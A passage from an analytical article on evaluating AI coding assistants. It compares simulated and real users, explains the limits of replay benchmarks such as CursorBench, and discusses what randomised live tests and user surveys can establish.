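where *M* is the simulator's value and *H* is the human one. If people expressed annoyance in 20% of messages and a simulator did so in 5%, for example, the score would be 100 × 10/25 = 40. The overall index averages four groups of such scores with two others, which measure how closely the simulator matches people's success rates and their ratings of the agent. The best simulator scored 76.0. When the researchers compared groups of people with each other, the score was 92.7.

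Unlike real users, the simulators gave the agent all the information at once. They also complained less about its mistakes and rated it more highly. GPT-5.1's overall ratings were higher than people's by 18% of the scale. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic. A simulated developer might therefore ask for the next change when the warning disappears, even though a real one would object.

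Customer service is very different from programming, and the participants were acting out goals the researchers had given them. But other studies suggest the problem is more general. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also finds a large gap on coding and writing tasks, and reports that combining simulators with complementary habits narrows it. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compares simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and finds the simulated users are more polite and ask more questions. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) warns that evaluations with simulated users may make chatbots look more capable than they are.

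For replay evaluation, however, realistic behaviour on average is neither necessary nor sufficient for identifying the better model. Suppose that real users complain about 30% of the old model's outputs and 20% of the new one's. A simulator that complains about 10% and 5% is far too lenient, but its results still correctly favour the new model. If it instead complained about 22% and 28%, it would match the real average of 25% but wrongly favour the old model.

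A more direct test would be to show each real user one of two drafts, chosen at random, and have the simulator reply to both drafts in the same situations. If the simulator predicts which draft people complain about less, and by roughly how much, it is useful for comparing models. The drafts should come from models not used to build the simulator, since evaluators want to use it on new models. Zhou and colleagues took a good first step by testing whether simulators resemble people in general, but they did not test whether simulators respond to a change of draft as people do.

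### How Cursor combines a benchmark with live tests

Cursor's benchmark, CursorBench, pairs recorded requests with committed code. A tool called Cursor Blame traces the code back to the request that led an agent to write it. A new model then attempts the same request, and LLM agents grade the result. Jain says the task descriptions are deliberately short, like real requests. Many tasks come from Cursor's own private code, so models are less likely to have seen the answers in training.

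As in SWE-chat, requests where developers threw away everything the agent wrote are probably missing, because the data starts from committed code. The reference solutions also began as an agent's work, so the graders could prefer models that write like that agent.

Cursor keeps changing the tasks. The first version in its changelog, 3.0, covered editing, restructuring and fixing code. Version 4.0 added longer problems, including some that test whether the agent understands the user's intent. In version 4.1, Gemini 4 Neon has the best result, 65.4%, and the next two are 63.7% and 61.5%. Cursor cautions that small differences may not be statistically meaningful.

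Cursor supplements the benchmark with controlled experiments on live requests. Jain says these catch cases where an agent's output looks correct to a grader but works less well for developers. They can also show which parts of the product matter. When the company removed the agent's semantic search, which finds code by meaning instead of exact words, it learned that the search mattered most for tasks such as answering questions about large projects. A replay test might have missed this if its tasks came mainly from small projects.

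According to Jain, CursorBench's model rankings are closer to those from the live measures than public benchmarks' rankings are. The post includes a chart but no correlation, so readers can't compare the result with Copilot's. Some agreement would be expected anyway, because the benchmark's answers are code that users kept, and Cursor's live measures include how much code users keep. If users overlook the same kind of bug in both cases, the benchmark and the live measures can agree and both be wrong.

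### What random assignment can settle

If one group in a randomised test dismisses fewer suggestions and the difference is too large to be chance, the product change caused it. The test also avoids the main problem with replay, because people see the new output and react to it.

A test that finds no significant difference is less conclusive. In the first phase, dismissals rose by 16.0% with the merged model, but the 95% interval ran from a fall of 3% to a rise of 35%. The teams wanted to show that the new system was no worse than the old one, and this result can't rule out that it annoyed people considerably more. They acknowledge that a non-significant result doesn't prove the systems equal, and say they also consider the width of the intervals before a release.

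Random assignment also can't establish what the behaviour means. In the second round of live tests, two candidates met all the numerical criteria, but colleagues who tried them found that they made suggestions too often, inserted code in the wrong place and duplicated existing lines. The live averages hadn't revealed these faults, so the teams wrote 19 test cases covering the most important faults and ran them on every later candidate.

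The teams also surveyed about 200 of the most active internal users of the final model. Of the 25 who replied, 3 thought the suggestions had improved and 22 noticed no difference. This is mildly reassuring, but the respondents knew they were in an experiment and were comparing the new version with their memory of the old one. Six people complained about how suggestions behaved in the editor, including that some intercepted the Tab or Enter key. Tab also accepts a suggestion, so the log could have recorded an acceptance when a developer only wanted to indent a line.

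Surveying only the group with the new model wastes the main advantage of random assignment. The teams could have asked a random sample of both groups the same questions, without telling anyone which version they had. A second survey a few weeks later would have given users time to discover bugs in the code they had kept.
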